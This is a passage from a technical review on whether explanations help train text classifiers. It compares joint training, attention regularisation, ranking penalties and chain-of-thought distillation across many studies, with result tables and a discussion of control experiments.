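Here joint training made almost no difference at any size. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it needs more than the 2,500 training questions in QED. The alignment loss did best throughout, and with 500 questions it gained 8.4 points, compared with 2.3 for regularisation. Keeping the links therefore helped more than switching from joint training to regularisation, which added 1.5 points at that size.

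Hartmann and Sonntag summarise this experiment by saying that joint training needs more examples and "slightly underperforms" regularisation. The first claim fits the film reviews well, but the questions only show that 2,500 examples weren't enough. "Slightly" is fair for 1,200 reviews and for 500 questions, where the gap was 1.5 points. It is too mild for 600 reviews, where the gap was 6.3 points, or for 1,500 questions, where it was 4.5. The gap averaged 3.4 points over the six comparisons, more than joint training's best gain over training on labels alone.

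### Is highlighting worth the time?

If highlighting doubles the work, 600 highlighted reviews take about as much work as 1,200 labelled ones. Regularisation with the 600 highlighted reviews scores 81.5%, about the same as the 81.1% from 1,200 labelled reviews. Joint training does clearly worse, at 75.2%.

The doubling is only a typical figure. At 1.6 times, the lowest ratio that Zaidan and colleagues measured, 600 highlighted reviews would take as long to annotate as 960 labelled ones. Interpolating between the figures for 900 and 1,200 labelled reviews gives about 79.4% for 960. Regularisation would then lead by two points, but at 2.4 times it would probably fall behind.

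To save annotation time, joint training would need much faster annotators than regularisation would. It reached 80.0% with 900 highlighted reviews, and labels alone would need about 1,040 reviews to match that, so highlighting would save time only if it added less than about 16% to the time spent on each review. On the questions, the alignment loss reached 49.6 with 1,500 examples, just above the 49.0 that answers alone reached with 2,500. Marking the links as well as the answer would therefore save time if it took less than about 1.7 times as long as marking the answer alone, but the researchers don't report how long it took.

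If the highlights already exist, their cost doesn't matter, and regularisation was the better choice at every size in both tables.

### The conflict with earlier results

Melamud and colleagues found that joint training gained 10.9 points with 60 film reviews and 7.1 with 200, but Pruthi and colleagues saw no gain with 600 reviews from the same source.

In *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification*, Wang, Sharma and Bilgic (2022) reran Melamud and colleagues' joint model and found smaller gains of 3.8 points with 50 reviews, 1.5 with 70 and 3.7 with 210. These results reduce the conflict but don't remove it. The gains were smaller partly because their classifier trained on labels alone was better, reaching 86.4% with 210 reviews, compared with 83.8% with 200 in the original study. Their results are also less precise, because each is an average over five runs, compared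 with 30 in the original.

The table compares the four studies on film reviews. The figures from Bhat and colleagues are F1 scores and the others are accuracies.

| Study | Training reviews | Text that BERT read | Explanation loss | Labels only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamud and colleagues | 200 | Each sentence separately | Averaged over tokens | 83.8 | 90.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 210 | Each sentence separately | Same model as above | 86.4 | 90.1 |
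| Bhat and colleagues | 200 | Up to 512 tokens | Summed over tokens | 82 | 82 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 600 | Not stated | Whole highlight, unweighted | 75.5 | 75.2 |

The sentence weights in Melamud and colleagues' model let the highlights directly influence the predicted label, much as regularisation does. The weights probably contributed to the gains, but they can't explain all of the improvement, since the version without the weights also beat training on labels alone.

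Pruthi and colleagues may have started from such a low accuracy because BERT processed only part of each long review. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, fewer than an average review contains, and they do not explain in their paper or its appendix what happened to longer reviews. With labels alone, their classifier needed 1,200 reviews to reach 81.1% accuracy, while the one in Wang and colleagues' experiments reached 83.3% with 90. In another of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, on a different set of film reviews that are much shorter on average, BERT reached 91.5% with 1,000 examples. That task was to predict another model's labels, which may be easier, but the higher accuracy on shorter reviews is what one would expect if BERT processed only part of each long one.

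Cutting off a review removes the same highlights for both methods. Regularisation still gained six points, so lost text alone doesn't explain why joint training gained nothing.

The joint loss printed in the paper is a better explanation, because it affects only joint training. The probability of a whole highlight combines the decisions on all the tokens, so the explanation loss grows with the length of the text. Pruthi and colleagues add this loss to the label loss without a weight, whereas their attention penalty has a weight λ. At the loss per word that Zaidan and Eisner's highlight model reached, the explanation loss for a text of 512 tokens would be about 37, compared with a label loss of 0.7 for a random guess. A similar imbalance made Zaidan and Eisner's classifier worse until they reduced the weight on the highlights.

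The other studies fit this pattern. Joint training improved the predicted labels where the explanation loss was an average, but made no difference with 200 reviews where the printed formula is a sum. This is still an inference, because the studies also differ in how BERT processed the reviews, and their software may have included steps that the printed formulas omit. If it is right, Pruthi and colleagues' comparison partly measured the effect of a badly chosen loss weight, and a better weight might have helped joint training at 600 reviews.

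A table in the paper by Bhat and colleagues seems to reverse the result, listing 84 for attention regularisation on film reviews and 93 for joint training, but most of this nine-point difference has nothing to do with how either method uses highlights. They took the 84 from the earlier paper, where it matches the result for 1,200 reviews. Their own model had 1,600 reviews and started from a version of BERT pretrained on film reviews, and it reached 91 from labels alone.

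### Penalties that don't use attention

Wang and colleagues designed a different penalty and compared it with joint training on the same texts. It requires the classifier to be more confident about a text than about a copy without the highlighted sentences. Write μ for the classifier's score for the full text, where a score above zero means "positive", and μ′ for its score for the copy. The penalty for a positive review is

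log(1 + e^−(μ − μ′))

and for a negative review the two scores change places. Suppose a review consists of "The movie came out last year. The plot was decent. Acting was superb," and the annotator highlighted the last sentence. If the full review scores 2.0 and the copy without that sentence scores 1.5, the penalty is 0.47. If the copy scores 0, the penalty drops to 0.13. A second term compares the highlighted sentences on their own with the copy that lacks them. Both terms have loss weights.

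This is close to the 2007 masking constraint, but uses BERT instead of a list of word weights. It is also a form of regularisation and, like the attention penalty, needs no new head.

The researchers deliberately left out a third comparison, between the highlighted sentences alone and the full text. Requiring the highlighted sentences to score higher than the full text would force the classifier to treat the rest of a positive review as negative, even when it is neutral or mildly positive. The same mistake made "film" a negative word in the two-word example.

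The table gives accuracy on the film reviews and the aviation reports.

| Training texts | Film: labels only | Film: joint | Film: ranking penalty | Aviation: labels only | Aviation: joint | Aviation: ranking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 71.7% | 59.0% | 58.9% | 63.6% |
| 30 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 84.3% | 60.2% | 63.5% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 74.6% | 78.4% | 86.7% | 67.4% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
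| 90 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 88.2% | 68.7% | 75.6% | 85.0% |
| 130 | 84.7% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 73.0% | 76.4% | 85.2% |
| 210 | 86.4% | 90.1% | 89.5% | 72.0% | 80.9% | 85.6% |

With 30 film reviews, the ranking penalty gained 16 points and joint training gained less than one. Joint training caught up at around 130 reviews and was slightly ahead at 210. On the aviation reports it was still 4.7 points behind at 210, although its gain over labels alone had grown to 8.9 points. This is the clearest evidence that joint training needs more examples, because the version tested here does work.

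A third dataset gave smaller differences. The task was to tell articles on artificial intelligence from articles on cryptography, and BERT reached 80% accuracy after ten labelled examples. To reach 90%, it needed 93 articles with labels alone, 73 with joint training and 29 with the ranking penalty.

To reach 85% on film reviews, the classifier needed 148 reviews with labels alone, 97 highlighted reviews with joint training, or 36 with the ranking penalty. Joint training would therefore save annotation time only if highlighting a review took less than about 1.5 times as long as labelling it, while the ranking penalty would still save time if highlighting took four times as long. Joint training also looks worthwhile on the aviation reports, where it reached 75% with 87 highlighted reports and labels alone didn't reach that with 310.

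The experiment probably overstates the ranking penalty's advantage somewhat. For film reviews, the team chose settings using a separate set of 600 labelled reviews, far more than the 30 or 50 in training. A developer with only 50 labelled reviews couldn't do this. The team also tuned the ranking penalty's two loss weights at every training size, choosing from four values for each, while the joint model used its published learning rate and had no loss weight to adjust. Still, tuning alone is unlikely to explain the ranking penalty's lead with 30 training texts, which was 15 points on film reviews and 14 on aviation reports.

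Bhat and colleagues' sufficiency and completeness losses, which also mask words, did better than attention regularisation too. Unlike the attention penalty, the sufficiency loss doesn't specify how much attention each word should get. Attention regularisation may therefore not be the strongest alternative to joint training, even though researchers have studied it more.

### When examples are plentiful

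Pruthi and colleagues also compared joint training and attention regularisation on training sets of the same size, using highlights made by a model. A trained BERT classifier labelled film reviews and marked the 10% of words that mattered most to each decision. A second BERT learned to predict those labels. When trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights, it agreed with the first on 92.6% of new reviews. Averaged over six ways of choosing the important words, the two training methods differed by less than 0.1 points.

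The most useful highlights came from the first classifier's attention, and with these, regularisation still needed fewer reviews than joint training. It gained 2.4 points with 1,000 reviews and 2.6 with 2,000. Joint training gained 1.8 points with 2,000 reviews, 2.4 with 4,000 and 1.7 with 8,000, so it needed about four times as many reviews to gain 2.4 points. These highlights were machine-made, though, and may be easier to learn than human ones.

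*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent comparison on human highlights. It tests attention regularisation against Masked Rationale Prediction for classifying hate speech. Masked Rationale Prediction has to learn to predict highlights, as joint training does, but it learns them before the labels instead of at the same time. With about 16,000 English training posts, it had an F1 score of 0.699 for labels, against 0.682 for regularisation. On about 5,600 Portuguese comments, it scored 0.902, against 0.906 for regularisation. The team trained each model once, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

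Regularisation agreed better with the human highlights, with F1 scores of 0.65 against 0.50 in English and 0.75 against 0.55 in Portuguese. But the researchers took each model's highlights from its attention weights, which regularisation trains directly. They also tried replacing each label and highlight with an average over the annotators, so that words could have different target values. This didn't clearly improve the predicted labels. For regularisation, F1 was 0.673 or 0.678 in English and 0.896 or 0.909 in Portuguese, depending on the loss. The equal-attention assumption that Bhat and colleagues criticise may therefore matter little, at least for short posts.

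Attention regularisation often doesn't help when the training set is larger. In experiments by Kamp and colleagues, mostly with thousands of training examples, it improved the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. The largest benefit they single out was a 14% rise in F1 when BERT had to recognise arguments on new topics, compared with 1% on familiar topics. They used the same default settings almost throughout and didn't give the penalty its own weight, so better tuning might have improved these results. They knew of no systematic comparison of ways to use highlights across a wider range of tasks.

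### Does regularisation make a classifier use the right words?

Regularisation is usually said to work because it makes the classifier base its decisions on the highlighted words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this by measuring each word's importance in several ways, including some that the penalty didn't train. They trained classifiers on short snippets from film reviews and tested them on new snippets and on longer reviews of films, shops and other products. They averaged every result over 15 training runs.

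They measured agreement with human highlights by AUC, the probability that a highlighted word ranks above one that isn't highlighted. A random ranking scores 50. Penalising the last layer's attention raised its AUC from 35.6 to 78.6. The other measures changed much less. Two that take account of all the layers went from 59.0 to 64.5 and from 58.5 to 58.4. The researchers also looked at attention layer by layer and found that only the last layer had changed.

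This can happen because the lower layers have already mixed information from the rest of the text into each word's vector in the last layer. A classifier can put all its final attention on the position of "enchanting" and still use information from "film", if an earlier layer has copied it there. The penalty is then low, but the classifier relies on much the same words as before.

The penalty didn't improve accuracy on the new snippets, where the F1 score was 94.3 with it and 94.4 without it. On other kinds of reviews, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Part of this gain came from fewer bad training runs. On the longer film reviews from 2007, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points.

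Ferreira and colleagues then forced the classifier to depend more on the highlighted words. They used a measure that combines attention across all the layers, and required the penalty to stay close to the lowest value they could reach. This time, every measure of importance agreed better with the human highlights. For one of the measures that looks at the whole model, agreement rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But the classifier got worse, as the table of F1 scores shows.

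| Test data | Labels only | Penalty on last-layer attention | Forced reliance on highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New snippets | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Film reviews from 2007 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Amazon films and TV | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

The version that helped barely changed which words the classifier used, and the version that did change them lowered accuracy on all five test sets. One likely reason is that annotators don't mark every useful word, so a classifier that ignores the unmarked words loses information. The two losses also conflicted more as the researchers increased the loss weight. They note that earlier work found a similar trade-off in joint training.

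These results weaken the simplest account of why regularisation works with fewer examples. The classifier may not have learned to rely on the evidence a person would use, even though the penalty changes the label head's input immediately. The test also used short snippets and enough training data to reach 94% with labels alone, which left little to gain on familiar text. With 600 long reviews, finding the relevant passage is a much larger part of the problem, and the six-point gain there could still come from directing the classifier to that passage.

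## What changes when a language model writes the explanations?

Human explanations take a long time to collect. Crowd workers wrote more than half a million of them for e-SNLI, but a large language model can write that many after seeing a handful of examples. In *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote only seven explanations by hand for each dataset and generated the rest with GPT-3.

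Researchers also hoped that language models would write more consistent explanations. Li and colleagues suspected that human explanations had failed to improve T5 because many crowdsourced ones are illogical or ungrammatical. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* that inconsistent explanations can even make a model worse.

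Machine-written explanations can also be much longer. The human explanation for the blond child has 11 words. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5's explanations averaged between 32 and 55 tokens on three datasets, and newer reasoning models can produce thousands. A longer explanation can carry more information about the task, but it makes the explanation loss harder to balance against the label loss.

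### Distilling Step-by-Step

In the best-known experiment, *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to train a T5 model with 220 million. Training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" is called distillation. They first prepared about ten examples per task, each with an input, an explanation and an answer. They put these examples before each new input, and PaLM continued the pattern by writing an explanation and an answer. This is called chain-of-thought prompting.

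One maths problem is about Jesse, who has 16 square feet of carpet and wants to cover a room of 11 by 15 feet. T5 trains on the problem twice, with a prefix that determines which output it should write:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [label] and the problem | (11 × 15) − 16 |
| [rationale] and the problem | Area is length times width, so the room has 11 × 15 square feet |

The training loss is the usual one for joint training, and once trained, T5 receives only the "[label]" prefix.

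Hsieh and colleagues tested this on e-SNLI and three smaller datasets. ANLI is a natural language inference dataset with deliberately difficult examples, CommonsenseQA contains the questions explained in CoS-E, and SVAMP consists of short maths problems. The table shows results with human labels. Joint training on the share of the data given in the third column beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set. The last three columns give accuracy with all the data.

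| Dataset | Training examples | Share needed | Labels only | Joint training | Explanation and label in one sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 12.5% | 88.4% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| ANLI | 16,946 | 25% | 43.6% | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 8,766 | 75% | 62.2% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| SVAMP | 720 | 80% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 63.0% |

On e-SNLI, 12.5% of the data is about 69,000 sentence pairs, so explanations replaced some 480,000 labels. With all the data, explanations raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. They could replace so many labels because extra labels add very little once a model has about 69,000. Going from 12.5% of the data to all of it improved the jointly trained model by at most 1.1 points.

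The six-point gain on ANLI is the most convincing, since it amounts to 60 of the 1,000 test examples. The 2.9-point gain on SVAMP is about six problems out of 200, and the gain on CommonsenseQA is about 13 questions out of 1,221.

The researchers also trained T5 on PaLM's answers instead of human labels. Joint training again needed only 12.5% of the e-SNLI examples to beat a model trained on all of PaLM's answers without explanations. PaLM wrote the explanations in both sets of experiments. Human explanations exist for e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA, but the researchers never trained on them, so the results show that PaLM's explanations are better than none, but not whether they are better than human ones.

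Some of PaLM's explanations must have supported the wrong label, since PaLM made mistakes on every dataset. The paper doesn't describe any step for removing them, so joint training apparently works even when some explanations are wrong. Explanations from a weaker model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, also helped. With them, T5 gained 0.7 points on e-SNLI, 4.6 on ANLI and 1.1 on CommonsenseQA. Most of the gain disappeared only on the maths problems, where it fell from 2.9 points with PaLM's explanations to 0.4.

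The last column of the table shows why the two outputs need to be separate. In that experiment, T5 learned to write the explanation and then the label as a single text, which makes it an explain-then-predict model. With the same explanations, most or all of the benefit disappeared, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because the label now depends on whatever explanation T5 has just written, or because the explanation has many more words than the label and so dominates the loss, but the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

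### Fewer examples, more weight on explanations

Li and colleagues had tried joint training on machine-written explanations the year before. When GPT-3 answered a training question correctly, they could keep its explanation. When it didn't, they could either leave the question without an explanation or show GPT-3 the right answer and ask it to justify that answer. They tested three ways of collecting explanations and three ways of training T5 on them, using three question-answering datasets. All 27 combinations beat training on answers alone, by between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

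On CommonsenseQA, explanations helped more when there was less training data. They raised accuracy from 21.9% to 29.3% with 50 training questions and from 44.5% to 46.6% with 400, where guessing would give 20%. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the gain was larger with more data, at 2.7 points with 50 questions and 5.9 with 400.

The best loss weight also depended on the amount of data. On CommonsenseQA, the explanation loss counted nine times as much as the label loss with 50 questions, but only two-thirds as much with 400. This makes sense if a model can learn only a little of the task from a few labels. A weight tuned on a large dataset may therefore be wrong for a small one.

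The CommonsenseQA figures may be slightly too high. The dataset's test answers aren't public, so Li and colleagues reported accuracy on the development questions, and they seem to have used the same questions to choose among nine loss weights. Ordinary fine-tuning had no such weight to tune. OpenbookQA has a separate test set, so its results are more reliable.

### When long explanations swamp the label

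*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) examined how to combine explanations with labels on tasks such as topic classification and stance detection. The researchers assembled 34 Chinese datasets and had Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial language model, write 252,507 explanations. They gave it the correct label each time because human raters had found that this made the explanations much better. They then used the data to train versions of Qwen1.5, a family of language models.

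The researchers compared five ways of training. Two put the explanation and the label in one sequence, in either order. Two others trained the model to produce them as separate outputs, as Hsieh and colleagues did, but differed in how they averaged the loss. The table gives average scores over five tasks. The model wrote an explanation before each label in the "explanation first" column and produced the label directly in the others.

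| Student size (parameters) | Labels only | One sequence, explanation first | One sequence, label first | Separate outputs, one shared average | Separate outputs, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| 7 billion | 88.5 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

Only the last method beat training on labels alone at every size. If a label has two tokens and its explanation has 98, averaging the loss over all 100 tokens gives the label 2% of the weight. Zaidan and Eisner had the same kind of imbalance with highlights. Averaging the loss separately for the label and the explanation, then adding the two averages, gives the label half of the weight, however long the explanation is.

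Results for individual tasks fit this account. With the 7-billion-parameter model, label-first training in one sequence lowered the score most on the task with the longest explanations, from 89.5 to 77.3, and only from 87.5 to 85.2 on the task with the shortest. With separate averages, both tasks improved slightly. Results were also best when the label and explanation were weighted equally.

The successful method also differed in always putting a text's label and explanation in the same training batch, so the comparison with the shared average doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. The gains were small for the two larger models in the table, at 0.3 and 0.4 points. Explanations helped the smallest model most, especially on tasks it had not trained on. On Chinese linguistics, for instance, training on the other tasks raised its score from 7.7 to 26.9 with labels alone and to 41.1 with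 explanations.

Even models that had learned from explanations did better when they didn't write one before the label. Writing one first lowered the average score from 77.0 to 65.5 for the smallest model trained with separate averages, and from 91.8 to 88.1 for the largest. When the team read 7-billion-parameter model outputs that had gone wrong in this way, they found mostly misreadings of the text and few errors of logic. A long explanation covers more of the input than the label requires, so there are more chances to misread something.

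In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) of NVIDIA found a similar imbalance in a very different setting, where they trained models to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. The teacher was Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, and the main student was the same model cut to half its size. The full training set has about 5,200 tokens per headline, including the instructions, while a label has only one to three.

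Training on the whole response with an unweighted loss was unstable, and the student didn't reliably learn to classify. Ghita and colleagues then averaged the loss separately over label tokens and explanation tokens, and tried five weightings of the two averages, from 1% to 99% on the label. An equal split was the most stable. With that split, the student classified headlines better than three alternatives at every training-set size, even the smallest.

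That student wrote its explanation and label in one sequence, a format that did badly in other experiments but can apparently work with equal weighting. However, the student also learned from the teacher's full probability distribution at every token, which carries more information than the text alone. A second student learned only from the text, by updating a small set of added parameters, and its gains soon levelled off. The label-only version of that student had different settings, so the effect of explanations is hard to isolate. People labelled none of the test headlines, so all the scores measure agreement with the teacher.

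Ghita and colleagues could train on the reasoning of their teacher model, Qwen3, because it is an open model. The reasoning of many commercial models is hidden, and *Position* (2026) gives this as one reason to train small models on answers alone. Developers can still ask such a model for a written explanation, as Shi and colleagues did, but the explanation may be quite different from the reasoning behind the answer.

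### Lower accuracy, better calibration

Zhu and colleagues tested explanations on a much wider range of tasks, using 18 English datasets with 20,000 training examples each. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the team kept only those that led to the right answer. The student, LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters, learned to write the explanation and then the answer. Compared with training on answers alone, accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. It rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems, but fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the task is to recognise duplicate questions. A search for better training settings only halved the drop on QQP.

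Explanations helped most on tasks where the model was otherwise inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

change in accuracy = 0.67 − 0.80 · (accuracy with labels only)

The paper prints a plus sign before 0.80, which looks like a misprint because it would predict the largest gains on the easiest tasks. With a minus sign instead, the estimate implies that explanations stop helping once label-only accuracy reaches about 84%, a level that many text classifiers exceed.

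Calibration improved more often than accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. If a model is 80% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% right, its calibration error on that group is 0.2. Explanations reduced the average calibration error on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the largest improvements, it fell from 0.51 to 0.06.

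Four of those five were the maths datasets, and across all 18 the improvements in calibration and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is badly calibrated, so becoming more accurate on hard problems improves both measures. The calibration benefit is likely to be much smaller for an ordinary text classifier.

To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced the explanations in three datasets with an equal number of placeholder tokens. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, so the content of the explanations had caused the drop, not their format or the extra tokens. The team also examined 100 cases in which the explaining model was wrong and the label-only model was right. In 75 the explanation was unreasonable or off-topic, and in another 23 it only repeated the question.

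A jointly trained classifier would avoid these errors. In the paper's appendix, "multi-task training" means training on a mix of datasets, each still with the explanation and answer in one sequence. Mixing them didn't change which datasets benefited. The 11 losses are therefore evidence about explain-then-predict, and the study doesn't show how joint training would have done on the same tasks.

### A failure with a very small student

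*Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (Feng, September 2026) reports a failure in a setup closer to joint training. The student had 64 million parameters, less than a third as many as the smallest T5 that Hsieh and colleagues used. It had small heads for its decisions and a language-model output for the explanation. One task was to decide whether restaurant reviews supported a claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and the other was to decide whether they contained enough evidence to answer a request for a recommendation.

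Three language models supplied decisions and explanations for 4,330 training examples. Feng compared seven ways of using this material with ordinary training on the dataset's own labels. Ordinary training had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class), at 0.586. A version that discarded responses likely to be wrong scored 0.530. Another version also gave more weight to the responses most likely to be right, but in three training runs it never correctly classified a refuted claim.

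Mistaken labels, rather than the explanations, may have caused the drop, because the students with teachers also learned their decisions from those teachers. One of the seven versions used no explanations. Only 353 of the training examples had human labels, and the test set had 267 examples. The experiment does show that a classifier trained on a teacher's output can be poor even when that output is filtered for correct decisions.

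### Why did human explanations do worse?

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues found that human explanations did not change accuracy on e-SNLI, whereas PaLM's explanations improved T5 on the same dataset. The experiments differ in several other ways, so this contrast doesn't establish that machines write more useful explanations than people.

| | Camburu and colleagues | Hase and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hsieh and colleagues |
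|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the explanations | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | PaLM |
| Student | LSTM | T5 with 220 million parameters | Same as Hase | Same as Hase |
| Pretrained as a language model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| e-SNLI training pairs | About 550,000 | 10% of the dataset | Not used | 549,367 |
| CommonsenseQA also tested | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of explanation loss relative to label loss | 0.67 | 1 | Tuned for each experiment | Not stated |
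| Effect on accuracy | None | About none | +0.6 to +1.5 points on CommonsenseQA | +1.1 points on both datasets |

Pretraining could matter because T5 can already write fluent English, while the LSTM decoder had to learn grammar from the explanations. The LSTM decoder also received the correct label, but this seems less important for T5. Li and colleagues trained T5 with and without the answer as a starting point for the explanation, and neither version was consistently better.

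Comparing Li and colleagues with Hase and colleagues is fairer, since both used the same size of T5, the same kind of loss and questions from CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues presented their gains as a clear contrast with the earlier result. But a test on about 1,200 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so a one-point improvement could easily go undetected, and the two results may not conflict.

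Human explanations can also help. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, they improved BART-large on e-SNLI by as much as PaLM's explanations improved T5, although the models and amounts of data differed.

Dhaini and colleagues compared human and machine explanations directly, but gave them to the classifier as part of its input during both training and testing. They used 840 pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims, and averaged the results over four encoders. On e-SNLI, the best machine explanations raised accuracy by 19 points, and human explanations by about 29. On the health claims, machine explanations helped more than human ones.

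Human explanations may do better than model-written ones on e-SNLI mostly because they reveal the label. Dhaini and colleagues told the language models not to hint at the label, but the crowd workers had no such instruction, and their explanations almost always reveal it. A jointly trained classifier can't use such hints when it labels a new text.

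## When does the content of the explanation matter?

Joint training could improve a classifier even if the explanations contained no useful information. Caruana's shuffling test ruled this out in the road-marking and doorknob experiments, but most of the rationale experiments described so far have no such control.

### Meaningless highlights

Pruthi and colleagues included two controls in their experiments with a machine teacher, which marked 10% of the words in each film review. For random highlights, they marked 10% of the words at random. For label-coded highlights, they marked the first 10% if the label was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. In a 200-word review, that means words 1 to 20 or words 21 to 40, regardless of what those words are.

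No encoder can predict random highlights. A tagging head can do no better than give every word a 10% chance of being highlighted, which leaves a loss of about 0.33 per word. Label-coded highlights depend only on the label, so learning to predict them means learning the label a second time and provides no information about which words matter.

The table shows the percentage of new reviews on which jointly trained students agreed with the teacher. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. The last row gives the result for the best of seven methods for finding the words that influenced the teacher's predictions.

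| Highlights | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 8,000 reviews | BiLSTM with attention, 4,000 reviews | BERT-base, 4,000 reviews | BERT-base, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Random | 75.8 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Label-coded | 77.4 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Best real method | 79.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

For the plain BiLSTM with 4,000 reviews, the best real highlights raised the score by 8.4 points, random ones by 4.7, and label-coded ones by 6.3. The median score of the seven real methods was 77.3%, no better than the label-coded control. A meaningless second task could therefore produce most of the gain that a reader comparing only the first and last rows would attribute to the content of the highlights.

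This student also had a lot of room to improve. Without any highlights, it reached 85.1% with twice the data, and a version with an attention layer reached 85.8% with the same data. A network learning this badly may benefit from almost any extra training signal. In the other four columns, neither control gained more than 1.3 points.

For the plain BiLSTM with 4,000 reviews, all seven real methods differed significantly from training without highlights, while neither control did. But one of the seven, DeepLIFT, gained only 3.7 points, less than either control. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that the controls had no effect.

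The content of the highlights clearly mattered for BERT. The best highlights produced statistically significant gains at both training sizes. Random highlights produced an insignificant gain of 0.5 points at the smaller size and a significant loss of 0.4 points at the larger. A larger BERT showed the same pattern. But most of the real methods also did little for BERT. With 8,000 reviews, their median was 94.7%, slightly below the 94.9% without highlights.

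Bad highlights do much more harm in attention regularisation than in joint training. With 1,000 reviews, label-coded highlights lowered BERT's agreement with the teacher from 91.5% to 82.8%, and random ones lowered it to 90.6%. The penalty moves the classifier's attention to the opening of the review, so the label head has to rely on the text there. In joint training, the explanation head can learn much of a useless task without changing the encoder, which partly protects the classifier from bad highlights but can also waste good ones.

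Pruthi and colleagues also randomly deleted from 0% to 100% of the human highlights in film reviews, in steps of 10%, and trained students on the results with attention regularisation. The students did worse as more highlights were deleted, with a correlation of −0.72. The researchers did not repeat this test with joint training.

### Scrambled explanations

For free text, a comparable control is to replace the explanation with words that don't explain anything. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) did this with Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The task was to rate, on a five-point scale, how natural a conversation sounds. Larger models supplied the ratings and explanations for 10,000 training conversations.

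The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted ratings, averaged over seven test sets. Lower is better.

| Training text added to the rating | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Training on random dictionary words gave about a fifth of the improvement that real explanations did, and made results on some test sets slightly worse. Words drawn from explanations of the same rating gave about half. These words are unordered and unrelated to the particular conversation, but they show the model what kind of vocabulary goes with a low or high rating. The other half of the improvement required explanations that make sense and fit the conversation. Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act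 as a form of regularisation, like the noise that developers add to images when training vision models. But the results come from a single pass through the training data, before overfitting becomes a serious problem, so regularisation may not fully explain the improvement from random words.

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) shuffles the words in each explanation but keeps the explanation with its own question, using three small language models and three sets of questions. Shuffling lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points when the student model wrote the label first, as in joint training, but by 37 points when it wrote the explanation first.

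The large drop occurs because a student that learns from scrambled text also writes scrambled text, and then has to base its answer on it. The small drop shows that any benefit a label-first student gets from an explanation depends very little on grammar or the order of the argument. A shuffled explanation still contains the important words, much as a highlight does. This is a reason to doubt that joint training makes much use of the extra information in free text, such as the fact that blond hair rules out brown hair.

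Matching each explanation to the right example seems to matter more, although the evidence comes from prompting rather than training. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gave language models a few worked examples whose explanations had been swapped with each other. This usually lowered accuracy, markedly on e-SNLI. Explanations from a different dataset lowered it consistently.

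Training on explanations with good content can also fail to help a classifier. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) describes a model trained to write an explanation and a verdict on whether an image and its text are harmful in combination. On one dataset its macro-F1 was 78.4, compared with 88.4 for a model trained on verdicts alone. The researchers concluded that it had learned a template for writing explanations rather than the inference that connects the evidence to the verdict.

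### Information that the labels don't reveal

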